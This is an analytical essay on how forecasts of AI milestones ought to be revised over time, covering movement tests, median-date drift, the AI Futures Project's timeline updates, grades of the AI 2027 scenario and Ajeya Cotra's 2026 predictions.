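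The test becomes useful with many questions. As a rule of thumb, total movement should be at least 3, which takes about 15 resolved questions that start at 30%. The questions must also be independent, so 15 milestones whose forecasts all move on the same METR report are not enough. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% higher than it should have been. People who moved their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others.

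Some excess movement is just noise. If each published probability contains a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points, every revision adds 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 to expected movement. Monthly revisions over five years would add 0.11, half of what the whole forecast should accumulate. Errors of that size are plausible. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, one forecaster described where his dates fell between those of two of its authors, then corrected himself after looking more closely at his own numbers. He added that his views weren't very stable.

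*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Almost every model release gives an AI forecaster weak evidence, so she probably risks overreacting most weeks and underreacting a few times a year.

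### Why median dates move later

Most people follow AI forecasts through median dates, which behave differently from probabilities. With a constant hazard of 20% a year, the median is always 3.1 years away, so each year without the milestone moves it one year later, even though the forecast was sound. Averaged over all cases, including those in which the milestone arrives, the median still moves about three months later per year. The mean date doesn't drift on average, because early arrivals move it earlier by enough to exactly offset the delays in the other cases.

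How far a forecast should move as time passes depends on how it was made. Under Laplace's rule of succession, each year without success lowers the estimated chance of success and moves the median date two years later. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend can also use intermediate scores. If the ECI is at 179 in September 2027, as the trend predicts, her median date for a score of 200 stays in mid-2029.

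Readers can't easily judge a forecaster from a series of published dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be likely for a coherent forecaster, because she may have given a small probability to an extreme outcome. Readers also need her variance or her probabilities for fixed dates. Her range doesn't have to narrow with each revision. An author at the AI Futures Project expects his uncertainty to fall on average, but says it could rise if the milestone starts to look further away, because later years are harder to tell apart.

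Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's median for "weakly general AI" moved 16 months, from April 2027 to August 2028. Most of that shift could come from the passage of time. If the hazard is constant, meaning that the milestone is equally likely to arrive in any month given that it hasn't arrived yet, 11 months of waiting would have moved the median to March 2028 with no other news. Only the remaining five months would need another explanation, such as greater pessimism about progress. On the same assumption, waiting alone would have lowered the chance of arrival by April 2027 from 50% to 27%, and the new median implies 22%, a further drop of five percentage points.

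If Metaculus's forecasters were following a trend instead, all 16 months need an explanation. They may have thought progress was slow or read the criteria more strictly, or different people may have taken part. The movement test can't help here, because any revision from 50% adds exactly as much movement as it removes uncertainty.

### Four revisions by the same forecasters

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. That comparison exaggerated the change, because 2027 was the date in their scenario, and their own forecasts were already later when they published it. Kokotajlo wrote that their timelines were now "a bit longer still".

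In April the forecasts moved the other way. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributed the changes to several factors. New models had kept up the fast trend, and METR had released a new version of its test. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the task horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

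That last change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. Roughly a third of his shift may therefore come from a new opinion about what the milestone requires. He formed that opinion because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so it isn't arbitrary, but it is a different kind of reason to revise a forecast than a faster trend.

The later updates are even harder to compare with each other:

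| | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main milestone | automated coder | automated coder | AI that replaces all human AI researchers |
| Condition | unclear | as fast as technically feasible | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Main measure | task horizon | coding uplift, task horizon and revenue | AI's effect on the pace of progress |
| Direction | earlier | slightly earlier | much earlier |

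In August, the AI Futures Project admitted that some of the authors had previously assumed nobody would slow AI down, although the documentation implied that they allowed for a slowdown. An author who had allowed for one would get an earlier date just by adopting the new condition of no slowdown.

The November revision is the most interesting for the movement test because one critic, Zvi, claims it was predictable. Lifland's median for replacing human researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi thinks people should have made much of this update months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He notes that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. If he is right, the forecasters underreacted to strong evidence and then caught up. But this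 is easy to say in hindsight, and companies have reasons to exaggerate, so a forecaster who waited for METR to look inside Anthropic may have judged the companies' statements correctly. The criticism would have better support from a prediction, dated before the report, that these particular forecasters would soon move their dates earlier.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario contained many predictions for 2025, so it is one of the few long forecasts that anyone can check partway through. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the pace of progress on each measurable quantity, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. In February, they put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

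The individual predictions in AI 2027 varied widely in accuracy. It predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. METR's 80% task horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The two ratios differ because that graph contained an error.

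The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories gave 58–66%, while averaging them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, AI has fully automated coding by March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace, that would take about 40 months, until summer 2028, and at 84% it would take about 27 months, until summer 2027. The choice of average therefore moves the date by about a year.

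The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors graded uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, at only 17%. One of them replied in the comments at the AI Futures Project that this grade was arguably too harsh. They had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before a METR study of developers came out, so the scenario started with more uplift than there was in reality.

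A note added in July raised the overall pace to about 75%, and in August the authors put it at 70–90%. They had more data by then, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where SWE-bench Verified had done very badly. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from faster progress. In November they calculated that, if METR's report is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. That measure is very close to the one with the worst grade in February. Naam, using OpenAI's and Google's data on real work, instead sees AI falling further behind the scenario every month.

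### Cotra's predictions for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% task horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record was then just under five hours. By early March she considered her forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's suite at least once.

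Her revision was reasonable on METR's central estimate, but less clearly so given the uncertainty in that estimate. From 12 hours in February, even the slow trend since 2019 would reach about 35 hours by December, and doubling every four months would reach about 68. But the low end of METR's interval was 5.3 hours, and from there the slow trend would reach only about 16. It may never be clear whether her original forecast was wrong, because METR had trouble measuring horizons that long.

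In the same post, she kept her estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research in 2026 at 10% (Planned Obsolescence). Under a constant hazard, seven weeks without the milestone would have lowered the estimate to about 8.6%, so keeping it at 10% was a small upward revision.

Cotra had also named ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year, giving five of them an 80% chance each and the other five a 20% chance each. In mid-August she graded them with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence). AI had managed, or probably had, three of the easier five: playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old, making a passable visual novel, and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Of the harder five, AI was nowhere near organising a wedding and came close only on writing a publishable mathematics paper, which she called beaten "in spirit".

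She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the count alone doesn't show this. With 60% of the period gone and a constant hazard for each task, she should have expected 3.7 arrivals (3.1 of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones), and she got three or four. Her conclusion depends on how close the remaining tasks looked, or on having expected most arrivals late in the year. Either reason could be valid, but ten predictions with several disputed results can't support a figure as precise as 30–50%.

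Her record also shows the danger of correcting for last year's mistakes. In 2025 she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. If she had cut her capability forecasts for 2026 in response, her forecast of the task horizon would have looked even worse by March.

### Do early results separate short from long timelines?

An early result helps a reader choose between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose she gives a short-timelines view a 20% chance of being right. If some benchmark result had a 60% chance under that view and a 50% chance under the long-timelines view, seeing it raises her 20% only to 23%. The two views probably imply similar probabilities for most benchmark questions a year ahead, which would explain why people with short and long timelines scored about equally in the AI Digest survey.

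Lifland and colleagues read METR's estimates as showing that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The result counts against his model, but even more against models that predict slower progress. If a long-timelines view had given it a 1% chance, a reader who thought Kokotajlo's model was 20% likely to be right would raise that to 50%. Her actual update should be smaller, because METR's range is wide and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

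Early questions are therefore more useful if they are about research speed, where the two camps' expectations differ, than about next year's test scores. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to find such questions. It works out what progress before 2027 would have to look like for Anthropic's prediction to be likely, and asks the company to publish intermediate predictions of its own. Even then the answer may come late. AI 2027's authors guessed that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to say confidently whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

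### Rules for revising

A forecaster should decide in advance what will make her revise. For the ECI forecast, she could check the record every six months and enter the new score, rebuilding the model only if by March 2027 the record had not moved or had already passed 179. Each outcome has about a 10% chance if the trend model is right. This keeps her from reacting to every release. She should also make an exception for evidence about the shape of the trend, such as METR's report, and write down beforehand what kind of evidence would count.

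Forecasters have to keep old versions of their forecasts public, with full distributions and dates. The AI Futures Project links to dated copies of its authors' forecasts, which are already useful. In August, Lifland was glad that his median for a superhuman coder had once been 2030 when the model's estimate was December 2028, because the later date now looked better. Three months later, he expected AI to replace human researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027. A forecaster's opinion of her old forecasts can change as quickly as the forecasts do, so she should keep the original list of predictions and grade all of it each time, even if she adds a better list.

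When several things change, she should change them one at a time and publish the date after each step. The simple trend model's median for an ECI of 200 would have moved like this between September 2025 and September 2026:

| Step | Median date |
|---|---|
| Forecast made in September 2025 | late 2030 |
| Enter the new record of 167, keep the old drift | early 2030 |
| Re-estimate the drift with the two new half-years | mid-2029 |
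| Start the data in March 2024 instead of March 2023 | autumn 2028 |

The revisions in the second and third rows come from new evidence and move the date about 16 months earlier. The revision in the last row moves it another eight months earlier, but it required no new evidence, so the forecaster could have made it at any time that year.
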